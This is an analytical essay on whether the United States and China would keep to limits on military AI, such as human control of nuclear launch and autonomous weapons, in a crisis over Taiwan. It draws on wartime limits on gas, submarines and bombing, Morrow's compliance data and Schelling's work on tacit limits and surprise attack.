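# Would the United States and China Hold Back Military AI in a Crisis?

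## What restraint in a crisis would mean

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and both are building it into their armed forces. Military AI covers software that sorts intelligence, suggests targets, guides drones or looks for weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks. American and Chinese experts have been meeting since 2019 to discuss limits on such uses. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson, a member of the group, proposed a way to choose which dangers to tackle first, and three other members added their own ideas. Whether either government would keep to a limit in a crisis is a separate question. A crisis here means a confrontation in which leaders think war is likely and time is short, including the first days of fighting.

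Restraint means not using, or using only within limits, a military capability that a state has and could gain from. Here, that means capabilities that depend on AI, such as faster targeting or automated cyberattack. The main reason for restraint is that the opponent has nuclear weapons. China could absorb a nuclear attack and still fire back, and RAND's *Denial Without Disaster* concludes that American commanders must now shape even their non-nuclear operations to avoid provoking Chinese nuclear first use. The faster China seemed to be losing, the greater that risk might be.

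### A crisis over Taiwan

Taiwan is the standard case because both militaries plan for it. China claims the island, a self-governing democracy of 23 million people, and has never ruled out taking it by force. The Pentagon's yearly report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025*, concluded that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. In guidance quoted by Stars and Stripes (2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made stopping a quick Chinese seizure of Taiwan the Pentagon's "sole pacing scenario", the case against which it measures its forces. The 2026 strategy that replaced this guidance does not directly mention Taiwan, according to *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think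 tank. The strategy does call for a strong defence along the First Island Chain, the line of islands running south from Japan that includes Taiwan.

A country can plan for a war without expecting one. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) reports that US intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that China had no plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no fixed timetable. Still, a Council on Foreign Relations survey of more than 600 American foreign policy experts listed a crisis between China and Taiwan among the dangers of 2026.

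Such a crisis would probably grow out of the military exercises that China now routinely holds around Taiwan. Justice Mission 2025, held in December 2025, simulated a blockade of Taiwan's main ports and the interception of its energy imports, with 14 coast guard ships taking part, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). In early November 2026, more than 100 Chinese vessels gathered unannounced and practised attacks on Taiwan's cities, a Taiwanese security official said in The Straits Times' *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say*. In *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t*, Yang (2026) thought the surge was more likely several overlapping operations than one coordinated exercise. If analysts cannot agree afterwards on what they saw, commanders watching it live will do no better. Big unannounced drills also make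 real preparations harder to spot and could sharply cut the time Taiwan and the United States have to respond, according to a US report quoted in the Taipei Times (2025).

The next step might be a quarantine or a blockade. CSIS defines a quarantine as an operation led by law enforcement to control traffic, and a blockade as a military campaign to cut it off. In one of its scenarios, China announces "enhanced customs inspection rules" for ships bound for Taiwan, and 48 hours later its coast guard, backed by the navy, starts boarding vessels that have not complied. If most shipping companies comply, the operation winds down after about a week. Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, explained in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that a blockade is an act of war and a quarantine is not. Only 13 percent of the American experts in a CSIS survey were completely confident that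 the United States would fight to break a quarantine.

A blockade would put Taiwan under pressure within weeks. The island imports about 97 percent of its energy and reportedly holds less than two months of coal and natural gas, according to CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*. In *Lights Out?*, Cancian, Heginbotham and their colleagues ran 26 wargames of a blockade and found that the pressure to escalate was hard to contain, though not irresistible. In five of the games, teams could choose their own level of violence. Some escalated to very high levels, but others found a way to de-escalate.

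A further step would be a campaign of missile and air attacks on Taiwan's air bases, radars, communications and leaders, which the Department of War says could stand alone or accompany a landing. The department also expects the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to struggle to assess the damage quickly enough to decide what to hit again. Targeting software could fill that gap. China need not take these steps in order, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission warns in *Chapter 11* (2025) that it is now better able to blockade or invade "with little advance warning". A quarantine allows people days to think and a blockade weeks, but a missile attack allows only minutes, so that is when waiting for a person to decide would do the most harm.

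### Five things a state could hold back

"Military AI" is too broad a category to restrain, since some definitions include even autopilots. Five uses matter enough in a crisis, and differ enough from each other, to need separate treatment.

**AI in nuclear launch decisions.** Nuclear command and control is the set of sensors, networks and people through which leaders detect an attack and order nuclear use. AI could read the warning data faster than officers can. At the extreme, it could order retaliation after an attack had killed the leaders or cut them off, so that no enemy could expect to avoid retaliation. The obvious limit is to require that a human decide on launch. AI could still influence that decision through a decision-support system, which is software that analyses or recommends while a person formally decides. Such a system could report to a president that missiles are on the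 way and that six minutes remain. A stricter limit would also keep AI out of the warning system, or require a second source of warning that does not rely on AI.

**AI-run cyberattack on nuclear command and control.** An attacker who could blind the other side's sensors or cut its launch orders might hope to fight without fear of nuclear retaliation. AI makes the search for a way in faster and broader. Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, suggested in the exchange with Sisson that both countries pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command, control and communications. It is hard to define where those systems end because, as Chinese participant Sun Chenghao pointed out, many missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. If the pledge covered the shared satellites, it would also protect a large part of the enemy's conventional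 war effort, but it would not protect much without them.

**Weapons that choose their own targets.** An autonomous weapon, roughly as the Pentagon's directive defines it, is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. Its advantage is clearest where the enemy jams radio links. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Russia's V2U attack drone, which can operate without radio control and can reportedly find, choose and hit a target by itself. A limit could require a person to approve each attack, or it could let the weapon choose only within a set area, for a set time, or among certain kinds of targets, such as warships at sea.

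The Altius, an American drone made by Anduril, illustrates two common terms for a person's role in operating a weapon. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", meaning the drone can carry out the whole mission while a person watches and can stop it. In the field, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator has to make the final call on each target. That is "in the loop", where nothing happens until a person approves it. Because the only difference is what the drone is permitted to do, a limit on autonomy can be easy to adopt and to drop.

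One form of restraint would limit the pace and volume of AI-generated targeting, in which software picks targets for people to attack. Israel used a system called Lavender in its war with Hamas to generate lists of people to kill, according to The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024). Such systems let a force strike more targets before they move or hide. Requiring human approval is not enough, since an officer can approve every name on a list without examining any of them. Sun warned that in many systems the human role shrinks to formal approval. A meaningful limit would have to set a minimum time for reviewing each target, cap the number of targets per day, or rule out whole classes of target, such as missile bases on the Chinese mainland.

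**The most advanced general AI models, used for strategic gain.** These models can write software, plan and do research across many fields. A government with better models than its rivals might find thousands of flaws in enemy networks, plan campaigns better or speed up weapons research. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump as saying in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", using the abbreviation for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI. A limit might bar such models from named tasks, such as planning a disarming attack. This limit is the vaguest of the five and probably the hardest to check, since the same model can serve both a bank and a cyber command.

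### Forgoing, limiting, and who agrees to it

Restraint could mean forgoing a capability altogether or using it only under a rule. Brookings, the think tank that co-hosts the expert meetings, calls swearing off military AI "unachievable" because it is already used in autopilots, targeting systems and intelligence analysis, and recommends agreed boundaries on its use. That is surely right for AI as a whole, but the two countries could still forgo it for narrow uses such as launch decisions or attacks on nuclear networks, where any use would clearly be a breach. Limits on use run into cases that nobody foresaw. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that a scout spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is then unclear whether the drones may hunt the tanks down one by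 one, because the commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists.

Restraint can also be unilateral, agreed or tacit. Anduril's drone, which is run with more human control than it needs, is a small example of unilateral restraint. An agreed limit is one that both governments have stated, as when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping said in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A tacit limit is unwritten, and each side keeps it because it sees the other doing so. One example is the unofficial centre line in the Taiwan Strait, which dates from the late 1950s. According to the Department of War, China honoured it until 2019. In October 2024, 111 Chinese aircraft crossed it during a single day of one exercise.

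Radar shows when an aircraft crosses a line, but not whether a drone is waiting for its operator's approval. Kahl noted that it is hard even to tell whether a military platform uses AI, and that the openness needed to prove compliance could reveal secrets to the other side. The difficulty of checking compliance weakens tacit limits in particular, because they rest on reciprocity, with each side keeping the limit only as long as the other does. Reciprocity works best when each side can quickly notice and answer a breach. That may take minutes when the limit is a line in the sea, but could take longer than the war itself when the limit is a software setting.

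### What would count as success or failure

A limit has held if, during a crisis, a state had the capability ready and a military reason to exceed the limit, but stayed within it. It has failed if the state deliberately exceeded it, or kept its wording but interpreted it so loosely that it no longer restricted anything.

| What the state holds back | The limit has held if | The limit has failed if |
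|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear launch decisions | Leaders decide, with the time and means to reject a machine's warning | Leaders let software order a launch, or follow its advice without a real chance to question it |
| AI-run cyberattack on nuclear command and control | Attackers leave these networks alone, even where conventional forces share them | Attackers disable them, including as a foreseen side effect of another attack |
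| Weapons that choose their own targets | Operators keep to the rule after jamming starts to cost them hits | Commanders remove the approval step or widen the permitted area or targets |
| Pace and volume of targeting | Reviewers take the required time although the list is growing | Reviewers approve targets faster than they can examine them |
| Most advanced general models | Planners do without the model in the named tasks | Planners use it for those tasks, openly or secretly |

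Leaving a weapon unused because it is unreliable or unneeded may look like restraint, but it does not pass this test. A limit kept out of fear of retaliation does pass, though we should expect it to be less dependable where retaliation is unlikely. Telling these cases apart requires evidence of what leaders knew and wanted. Admiral Swift made a similar complaint about deterrence, that officials credit their own strategy whenever an attack has not happened and rarely study why it did not.

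A limit that survives a month of exercises may not survive the first hour of missile strikes, so the useful finding is often when it broke and who broke it. Sisson distinguishes a technical failure from a government's decision to use a system dangerously, and only the decision is a failure of restraint. But the country under attack may be unable to tell which occurred, so a malfunction on one side can lead both to abandon a reciprocal limit.

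### Why a promise made in peace is weak evidence

A promise is easy to make in peacetime. A government that means to keep it and one that would abandon it under pressure can both sign, so the signature does little to distinguish them. This applies to the understanding of November 2026. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports the US treasury secretary's account that Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Such a promise is harder to keep in a crisis, because the advantage of breaking it is worth more, suspicion of cheating grows, and the people who could clear up a misunderstanding may not be talking. The Department of War notes China's record of cancelling military contacts when tensions rise; in late 2024 the PLA turned down a meeting with the US defence secretary and ignored a request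 for a call from America's top general.

Even people who favour limits tend to propose them for conditions calmer than a crisis. Kahl's list includes a pledge that a person must authorise any use of weapons when American and Chinese forces meet, but only "in peacetime and routine encounters", such as one ship shadowing another. He may well have judged that nothing broader was negotiable.

A promise can still do some good if it changes the equipment and training soldiers have when the crisis comes. A drone that cannot attack without an operator's approval would be better evidence of restraint than a signature, as would units that have practised holding fire when they lose their radio links. Those choices require a state to give something up in advance. They can also be reversed, since where design and standing procedure require an operator's approval, new software and a new order could remove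 that requirement.

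## Limits on gas, submarines and bombing, 1899–1945

Between 1899 and 1939 the great powers promised one another not to use poison gas, not to sink merchant ships without warning and not to bomb civilians. They also agreed to cap the size of their battle fleets. In the world wars, states that had the weapons ready and badly wanted to win broke most of the promises about fighting. Gas was a partial exception. Armies used it on a huge scale in the First World War, but in the Second the main European enemies held stocks of it for almost six years and never began a gas war.

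### Poison gas

The first ban was narrow. At The Hague in 1899, governments promised not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases" (International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*). The promise applied only in a war among signatories, and it lapsed as soon as a non-signatory joined the war. Britain did not join the declaration until August 1907, according to a notice in its foreign ministry's treaty archive (FCDO 1907). By 1914 the declaration bound all the main armies on the Western Front.

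Those armies approached the limit with irritants before breaking it with lethal gas. French troops fired tear gas from rifle grenades in August 1914, and German gunners fired irritant shells at the British that October and at the Russians in January 1915, according to 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*. None of these attacks worked. On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened almost 6,000 cylinders and let the wind carry more than 160 tons of chlorine towards unprotected French colonial troops. More than 1,000 French soldiers died, according to Scientific American's *A War of Poison Gas, 1915*.

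Germany argued that it had not violated the declaration, which covered only projectiles, because it had released the gas from cylinders. The political scientist James Morrow notes in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009) that Germany later used gas shells as well, which clearly violated the declaration. Britain took five months to respond with its own chlorine, at Loos in September 1915. Germany also stayed ahead in developing new gases, so its commanders could expect to benefit from gas warfare even after the enemy had gas too. By the end of the war, shells and mortar rounds had delivered most of the gas, and gas had killed or injured roughly 496,000 soldiers from France, Germany, Britain and the United States.

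After the war, the League of Nations asked its military advisers about a new ban on gas. They replied in 1920 that gas was cruel, but no crueller than other common methods if used only on soldiers, and that limiting peacetime production would not stop its use in war. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, also describes an early version of the dual-use problem. The French delegate René Viviani argued that preventing the use of gas would require preventing its manufacture, and industry needed many of the same chemicals. A ban drafted in Washington in 1922 never took effect, because the same treaty restricted submarines and France would not ratify it.

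The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had more success because it required less. It banned the use of gas and germ weapons in war but let states make and store them, and it provided for no inspections. Zanders calls it a contract because if one side broke it, the other could reply with gas. The Nuclear Threat Initiative explains in its guide *Geneva Protocol* that many governments explicitly reserved this right when they ratified, which in effect made the protocol a promise not to use the weapons first. A government that wanted to keep gas out of a war therefore had good reason to stockpile it, so that it could threaten to retaliate.

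Britain and Germany exchanged pledges not to use gas first when war began in 1939. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, the political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1994) collected the incidents that could have ended this restraint. In September 1939 Polish defenders used mustard gas at a bridge near Jasło and killed several German soldiers. The German command correctly assumed that Poland's leaders had not ordered it, and General Franz Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using it as propaganda. In the summer of 1941 German units reported five Soviet gas attacks, and 12 soldiers had mustard gas wounds, but their superiors decided that the evidence was too weak. In December 1943 a German raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. The gas poisoned sailors and townspeople, and the Allies tried to hide the cause. When a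 German shell later released gas from an Allied depot at Anzio, the Allied commander told his German opponent that the release was an accident, and the German officer believed him.

In each case somebody had a pretext to use gas and chose not to. Fear of retaliation was one reason, but the restraint had limits. In 1940 Britain planned to use gas against German troops if they landed on its beaches. In 1944 Churchill pressed for gas attacks on German cities after flying bombs began to hit London. His chiefs of staff refused to replace explosives and incendiaries, which they believed worked, with gas.

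China had no such protection. Japan used gas there extensively from 1937, and China had no gas to retaliate with, as Morrow notes. Italy had already used gas in Ethiopia. By 1942 reports reaching London left little doubt about what Japan was doing, but the British army preferred to ignore them because a gas war might spread to India. Legro found that the chiefs of staff still would not accept the evidence in 1944, when India was safe. Outsiders did nothing to enforce the ban. Ratification was not essential to keeping it either. The United States and Japan fought for almost four years without a gas war, though Japan ratified the protocol only in 1970 and the United States only in 1975, according to the list in *Geneva Protocol 1925*.

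### Submarines

The rule for submarines was stricter and, on paper, clear. Under the London treaty of 1930, which the naval powers reaffirmed in 1936, a submarine could not sink a merchant or passenger ship without first providing for the safety of the people on board. That usually meant surfacing and giving a warning, which exposed the submarine to attack by aircraft and other ships. Germany had a reason beyond the treaty to comply, because its unrestricted sinkings in the First World War had helped bring the United States in against it, and Hitler did not want to repeat the mistake.

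The first breach of the rule came on 3 September 1939, a few hours after Britain declared war, when the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* northwest of Ireland, killing more than 100 people. Hitler had ordered strict compliance, and the submarine command had repeated the order that day. The captain, Fritz-Julius Lemp, said that he had mistaken the liner for an armed ship because it was zigzagging without lights, but Legro found that it was neither zigzagging nor unlit.

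The aftermath of the sinking matters more for the question of restraint than the captain's motives. Britain treated the sinking as deliberate and took defensive measures, some of which strained the spirit of the London rules. German submariners then cited those measures in asking for freer rules. A naval staff member in Berlin suggested giving captains silent approval to sink darkened ships, provided they wrote in their logs that they had mistaken the ships for warships. The original sinking may have been an accident, and Berlin had forbidden such attacks, but by October, about a month later, Germany was attacking British merchant ships largely without restriction. Britain followed in the spring of 1940.

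The United States abandoned the London rules deliberately. On 7 December 1941, within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered its forces to "Execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". Both countries were parties to the rules. Fear of retaliation ought to have made Washington hesitate, because American ships carrying troops and supplies across the Pacific were highly vulnerable to the same kind of attack. But Japan made little use of its submarines against merchant shipping, and Morrow describes the result as a huge strategic advantage for the United States.

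Neither side faced a legal penalty for the breach. The Allied tribunal at Nuremberg found that Karl Dönitz, the commander of Germany's submarines, had violated the London rules, but it did not base his sentence on those violations. It cited British orders and Admiral Chester Nimitz's statement that American submarines had fought the same way from the day the United States entered the war.

### The bombing of cities

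No treaty governed bombing from the air. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, the powers' experts concluded that they could not ban aeroplanes from war or effectively limit their numbers, and the powers left the rules to a later conference. On 1 September 1939, President Franklin Roosevelt asked the governments at war or about to enter it to declare that they would not bomb civilians or unfortified cities, as long as their opponents did the same. Britain, France and Germany agreed. That exchange of statements is the closest precedent in this section for an understanding between two leaders about AI.

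It did not stop German aircraft from bombing Warsaw that same month. Germany could argue that Warsaw was a defended city and so a legitimate target, and historians still dispute the point. The limit lasted eight months between Britain and Germany, partly because Churchill and others thought Germany had the stronger air force and would win an exchange of raids.

It then broke in steps:

- On the night of 11 May 1940, the day after Germany attacked in the west, British bombers hit the German town of Mönchengladbach. Legro thinks this may have been an accident, and one historian suspects that the bomber force acted without waiting for the cabinet.
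- On 14 May German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam.
- On 15 May the British government approved a bombing campaign against Germany. Germany did not retaliate against British cities. Hitler reportedly put the early raids down to someone losing his head, or to the air force acting on its own.
- On 24 August, 12 German bombers missed their targets east of London and hit the capital, killing four people. Hitler had forbidden attacks on London and was furious.
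- The next day Churchill sent about 100 bombers to Berlin. In September Germany began its long bombing campaign against London.

Churchill may have been waiting for a reason to bomb Berlin. He had already asked about doing so on 20 July, with 1 September as a planning date, and a raid by 12 aircraft did not look like the start of a campaign. Or he may have wanted to draw German bombers away from the fighter bases on which Britain's defence depended, though Legro points out that there is little direct evidence for this and that the bases were not yet in their worst trouble. By the end of the war, the limit was gone. On one night in June 1945, American incendiary bombs destroyed 22 percent of the buildings in Fukuoka, a Japanese city of 323,000 people.

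In the summer of 1940, the British and German air forces each had to guess whether the other was bombing cities on purpose. A bomb on a city was easy to see, but bombers flying at night often missed by miles, so a stray raid looked much like a deliberate one from the ground. Germany interpreted the ambiguous raids as mistakes and Britain interpreted them as policy, and each interpretation fit what that country's air force already wanted to do.

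### Battleships

The naval powers had more success in limiting what they built. The Washington treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. It capped each battleship at 35,000 tons and stopped most new construction for ten years. Governments scrapped ships that were already afloat or half built. Some of the rivalry moved to cruisers, whose numbers had no limit until the London treaty of 1930.

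These limits lasted for more than a decade because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to conceal, so a rival would have had time to respond. Japan's leaders came to see the ratio as an insult and a handicap, but they ended the limits without a breach, giving the two years' notice that the treaty required in December 1934. Several European states have recently left the landmine ban in the same lawful way. In 1937 Japan started building the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the old limit, and hid the work behind screens.

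The naval treaties had expired before the crisis came, so they were never tested in one. Unlike a limit on use, however, a limit on construction can give rivals time to prepare for a country's exit, and Japan's rivals had two years.

### What the armed forces believed in

Legro argues that Britain and Germany kept their gas in storage during the Second World War but abandoned limits on submarines and bombing because of each military service's culture, by which he means how it thought wars should be fought. He tested this explanation on seven events covering all three kinds of weapon. Since both countries were fighting the same war, differences in what was at stake could not explain the differences in outcome.

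The German submarine force trained mainly to attack merchant shipping, and its crews learned never to miss an opportunity. The Royal Navy believed in battleships and regarded submarines as weapons for weaker powers. In December 1939 the British submarine *Salmon* had the German liner *Bremen* in its sights at 2,000 yards. It surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the rules required, rather than firing, and a German aircraft then drove it off. Britain's air force was committed to bombing the enemy's homeland. Its early chief, Hugh Trenchard, held that bombing's effect on morale outweighed the physical damage by 20 to 1. Germany's air force existed mainly to support the army. British officers disliked the civilian chemists who came with gas, and German officers thought gas would slow the fast advances their plans relied on.

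Legro compared his explanation, culture, with three others: that accidents and confusion drive escalation, that fear of being struck first drives it, and that armed forces always push for more freedom to fight. Culture fitted all seven events, while none of the other explanations fitted more than three.

That score somewhat overstates the theory's success. Legro himself judged what each service believed and what each rival theory would have predicted, and with only seven events from one war, he had plenty of room to read the evidence generously. Culture is also hard to separate from military usefulness. If German generals disliked gas because it would have slowed their tanks, they may simply have been right. The American submarine order is a further difficulty. By Legro's own account, the US Navy had neglected submarines between the wars despite their potential value against Japan, yet it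 dropped the London rules on the first day, after the attack on Pearl Harbor had sunk several of its battleships. A service can evidently change its mind very fast when it loses the weapons it prefers.

Still, the theory draws attention to a fact that treaty texts leave out, that leaders in a crisis choose from the options their armed forces have already built and rehearsed. Churchill had long doubted that bombing civilians could win a war. He came round to it in the summer of 1940, when bombing was the only way to strike Germany that his forces had prepared for.

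### Reciprocity across ninety years of war

Morrow instead studied many cases in less detail. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) reports his main findings, and his 2009 draft chapters set out the data. He and Hyeran Jo divided the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991 into pairs of enemies. They then scored how well each side complied with the laws of war toward the other on nine subjects, including gas, bombing, conduct at sea, prisoners and civilians. Of the 947 scores that rested on evidence, 41 percent showed full compliance, 32 percent high, 21 percent low and 6 percent none.

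Enemies tended to behave alike, with compliance scores no more than one step apart in more than 90 percent of cases. Their behavior was more closely linked when both had ratified the relevant treaty, and full compliance was also somewhat more common. Compliance was worst when only one side had ratified.

The subject of the rule mattered at least as much. Compliance was best on gas and worst on the treatment of civilians. Morrow attributes this difference to who is able to break the rule. Any soldier with a rifle can kill a prisoner or a civilian, but nobody can use gas until commanders issue it. When individuals commit violations, the other side cannot tell whether it is seeing a crime or a policy, so it retaliates and compliance breaks down. Morrow calls this problem noise. On the subjects with little noise (gas, ceasefires, bombing and conduct at sea), both sides complied fully in 57 percent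 of cases if both had ratified a treaty and in 37 percent if neither had. However, once either side broke one of these rules, ratification no longer helped.

The finding most relevant to a crisis is that the risk of a side's first violation was highest on the first day of a war and fell by more than half within a month. Morrow had expected this, since a state that sees an advantage in breaking a rule has no reason to wait. About 15 percent of possible first violations had occurred within a month, and more than 30 percent within six months. After one side broke a rule, the chance that the other would also break it within five days was almost five in six. Some of those second violations were probably planned anyway, but the data include dates and not motives, so it is impossible to tell which.

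States usually retaliated on the same issue as the original violation. Morrow found no regular pattern of states answering a breach at sea with gas, for example, which fits the fact that the limit on gas held even as cities were bombed. His draft describes exceptions. In August 1945, Japanese officers in Fukuoka beheaded 17 captured American airmen, citing the air raids. He also found that a government that broke one of the low-noise rules was more likely to break the others.

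The good record on gas overstates how much states held back. Morrow and Jo assumed that every state could have made chemical weapons, and they counted a state as compliant whenever specialist histories did not mention its using them. Many of those states had no gas and no plans to get any, so they had nothing to hold back. At least one side used gas in 23 of the 102 pairs of enemies, compared with 60 of 80 for bombing and 38 of 50 for breaches at sea. In the nine pairs where both sides used gas, their combined record was worse than for any other subject. The limit on gas seems to have either held completely or collapsed.

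Morrow's evidence also leaves a gap, because he measured ratified treaties, and Washington and Beijing have only leaders' statements about military AI. In his data, ratification made little difference to autocracies' behavior, apart from the extra deterrence when both sides had ratified. Democracies behaved better under treaties they had ratified, but without one they had the worst record of all. Bombing accounts for about a third of that shortfall. On this evidence, an informal understanding gives neither government much reason to trust the other.

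### Why some limits held

Set side by side, the wartime cases differ in ways that suggest which conditions mattered.

| Case | Could the victim reply in kind? | Did the force want the weapon? | Was the line clear? | Could others see a breach? | Had the force prepared? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, Western Front, 1915 | Only after five months | Yes, to end the deadlock | No, it covered only projectiles | Yes | Yes, Germany led | Failed |
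| Gas, Britain and Germany, 1939–45 | Yes | No | Yes, no gas at all | Yes, though accidents confused matters | To retaliate more than to go first | Held |
| Gas, Japan in China, from 1937 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but outsiders looked away | Yes | Failed |
| Submarines, Germany, 1939 | Partly, as Germany relied less on sea trade | Yes | Mostly | Yes, but not the motive | Yes | Failed within weeks |
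| Submarines, United States, 1941 | Yes, but Japan hardly did | Yes, once war began | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Failed within hours |
| Bombing, Britain and Germany, 1940 | Yes | Britain yes, Germany much less | No | Yes, but not the motive | Britain more than Germany | Failed after eight months |

Fear of retaliation helped restrain governments, and gas was used most readily against victims who had none. But fear alone was not enough. Britain and Germany eventually bombed each other's cities although each could retaliate, and the United States broke the submarine rule although its own shipping was exposed. The American order also shows that a clear rule was not enough, though clarity probably did help with gas. "No gas" leaves much less to argue about than "no bombing of undefended cities", and the economist Thomas Schelling later built a theory of unwritten limits around clear lines like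 this one.

The factor that best matches the results is whether the force wanted the weapon. Where commanders expected a real gain and had prepared for it, the limit failed every time. The only clear success was with gas, whose value both armies doubted. That makes it weaker evidence of restraint, because leaving an unwanted weapon in storage is not restraint in the sense used here. But British trials in 1939 found gas "a potential weapon of great value", and Germany's head of chemical warfare believed that a surprise attack would favour the attacker. Restraint seems to have needed both fear and doubt, each partly making up for what the other lacked.

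The greatest difficulty in applying these cases to AI is that almost all the violations were easy to see. Gas blistered soldiers, torpedoes sank ships and bombs burned houses. The victim always knew what had happened, even if it misjudged why. These cases don't show what happens to a limit when the victim cannot tell that it has been broken, as when a drone stops waiting for its operator's approval.

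### How far these cases can carry a forecast

Six cases are too few to estimate a probability. Five of them come from overlapping wars in which the same governments recur, so they are not independent, and the conditions tend to occur together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Morrow's larger sample gives better evidence on reciprocity and timing, but it includes no war between two nuclear-armed states. The prospect of nuclear retaliation could make leaders more careful than Churchill or Hitler was, or quicker to use any capability they thought could end a war before it turned nuclear.

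The cases can support a rough ranking of the five uses of AI described earlier. A rule that a human must decide on nuclear launch looks most like the limit on gas. Few people could break it, it leaves little to argue about, and commanders have their own reasons not to trust a machine with that decision. Limits on autonomous weapons and on the pace of targeting look more like the submarine and bombing rules, because forces would be giving up something they want and have trained to use, and a malfunction could be mistaken for a deliberate decision. AI-run cyberattacks on nuclear command networks fall somewhere in between, because the victim would have strong reason to retaliate but might not notice the attack in time. The most advanced general models fit none of the precedents well, although Viviani's complaint about chemicals applies to them too.

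If the limits on weapons and targeting break, the record suggests they will break early. Roosevelt's appeal held for eight months largely because Britain and Germany did little fighting on land or in the air over each other's territory until May 1940, and it began to break down within two days of the start of the German offensive. A missile campaign against Taiwan would open the war with a major offensive, without a similar period of limited fighting first.

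## Limited wars and nuclear crises, 1945–1991

The Cold War is the closest thing to a test of restraint between nuclear-armed rivals. From 1945 to 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union never openly fought each other, and no state used a nuclear weapon after August 1945. During the Korean War and the Cuban Missile Crisis, American presidents rejected attacks that senior generals wanted. But both countries also built forces that could launch within minutes of a warning, and the United States authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president.

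### Limits without talks

Enemies at war often cannot negotiate, or do not believe what they hear. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asked how they might still settle on a limit. Each side has to guess where the other expects it to stop, knowing that the other is making the same guess. He argued that both will tend to pick whatever option stands out, which he called a focal point.

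He tried the idea on informal groups of players. In one puzzle, two commanders each had to send troops to a line on a map without consulting the other. Each wanted as much land as possible but also wanted to avoid a clash. A river crossed the map, and 28 of the 43 players drew their line along it. The other 15 drew 14 different lines. The map also had several roads, so players couldn't be sure which one the other would choose. In another puzzle, players had to split $100 with a partner without communicating, and 36 of 40 asked for exactly $50.

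Schelling concluded that a limit is more likely to hold when it differs from the alternatives in kind and not just in degree. A bargainer who lowers a demand from 60 percent to 50 can plausibly stop there, but at 49 the other side will expect further concessions. A rule allowing "some gas" would have left Britain and Germany to guess how much, where and against whom. Both sides have a reason to respect a clear limit, even one that favours the enemy, because once either side crosses it, neither can count on finding another in time.

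Schelling's players had an easier task than governments do, since they gained nothing unless they agreed and had no way to cheat. He wrote that the theory gave no new estimate of how likely limits were, and that the limits in Korea and the absence of gas in the Second World War were more persuasive than his argument. He also saw that a government might refuse to discuss limits beforehand because a rival confident that a war would stay limited might be more willing to start one.

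The theory is more useful for sorting good candidate limits from bad ones. A rule that no machine may order a nuclear launch sets a limit in kind, while a cap of 200 machine-chosen targets a day sets one only in degree, and a commander under pressure will ask why it should not be 250. But unlike a river crossing, a violation of the launch rule would not be visible to the other side.

### How fear of surprise attack feeds on itself

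Two governments that both want peace may still fight because each suspects the other is about to strike. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether such fears could multiply even between rational opponents. His example was an armed householder who meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

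The version in his book uses simple arithmetic. Suppose peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth *h*, suffering one is worth −*h*, and simultaneous attacks are worth 0. Let *P* be the chance that the enemy will attack for reasons of its own. A side that strikes gains *h* only if the enemy was not already attacking, so its expected payoff is (1 − *P*)*h*. A side that waits gets 1 if the enemy does not attack and −*h* if it does, so its expected payoff is (1 − *P*) − *Ph*. Waiting is better as long as *P* is less than 1 − *h*.

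If *h* is 0.5, a leader can wait as long as they think the chance of an enemy attack is below 50 percent. If *h* is 0.9, they can wait only if they think it is below 10 percent. A capability that makes striking first more rewarding, such as a cyberattack that might blind the enemy's launch network, therefore means that weaker suspicion can lead to war.

So far there is no spiral. If the risk is below the threshold for both sides and both know it, fearing the other's fear does not make either more likely to attack. If it is above the threshold for either side, both attack at once. Schelling produced a spiral by adding a warning system that makes mistakes. A frightened government will set its system to miss fewer attacks, but the system will then raise more false alarms, which makes the government more likely to "retaliate" against an attack that never happened. Its rival now has more to fear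 and adjusts its own system in the same way, so the danger grows even though both are behaving sensibly.

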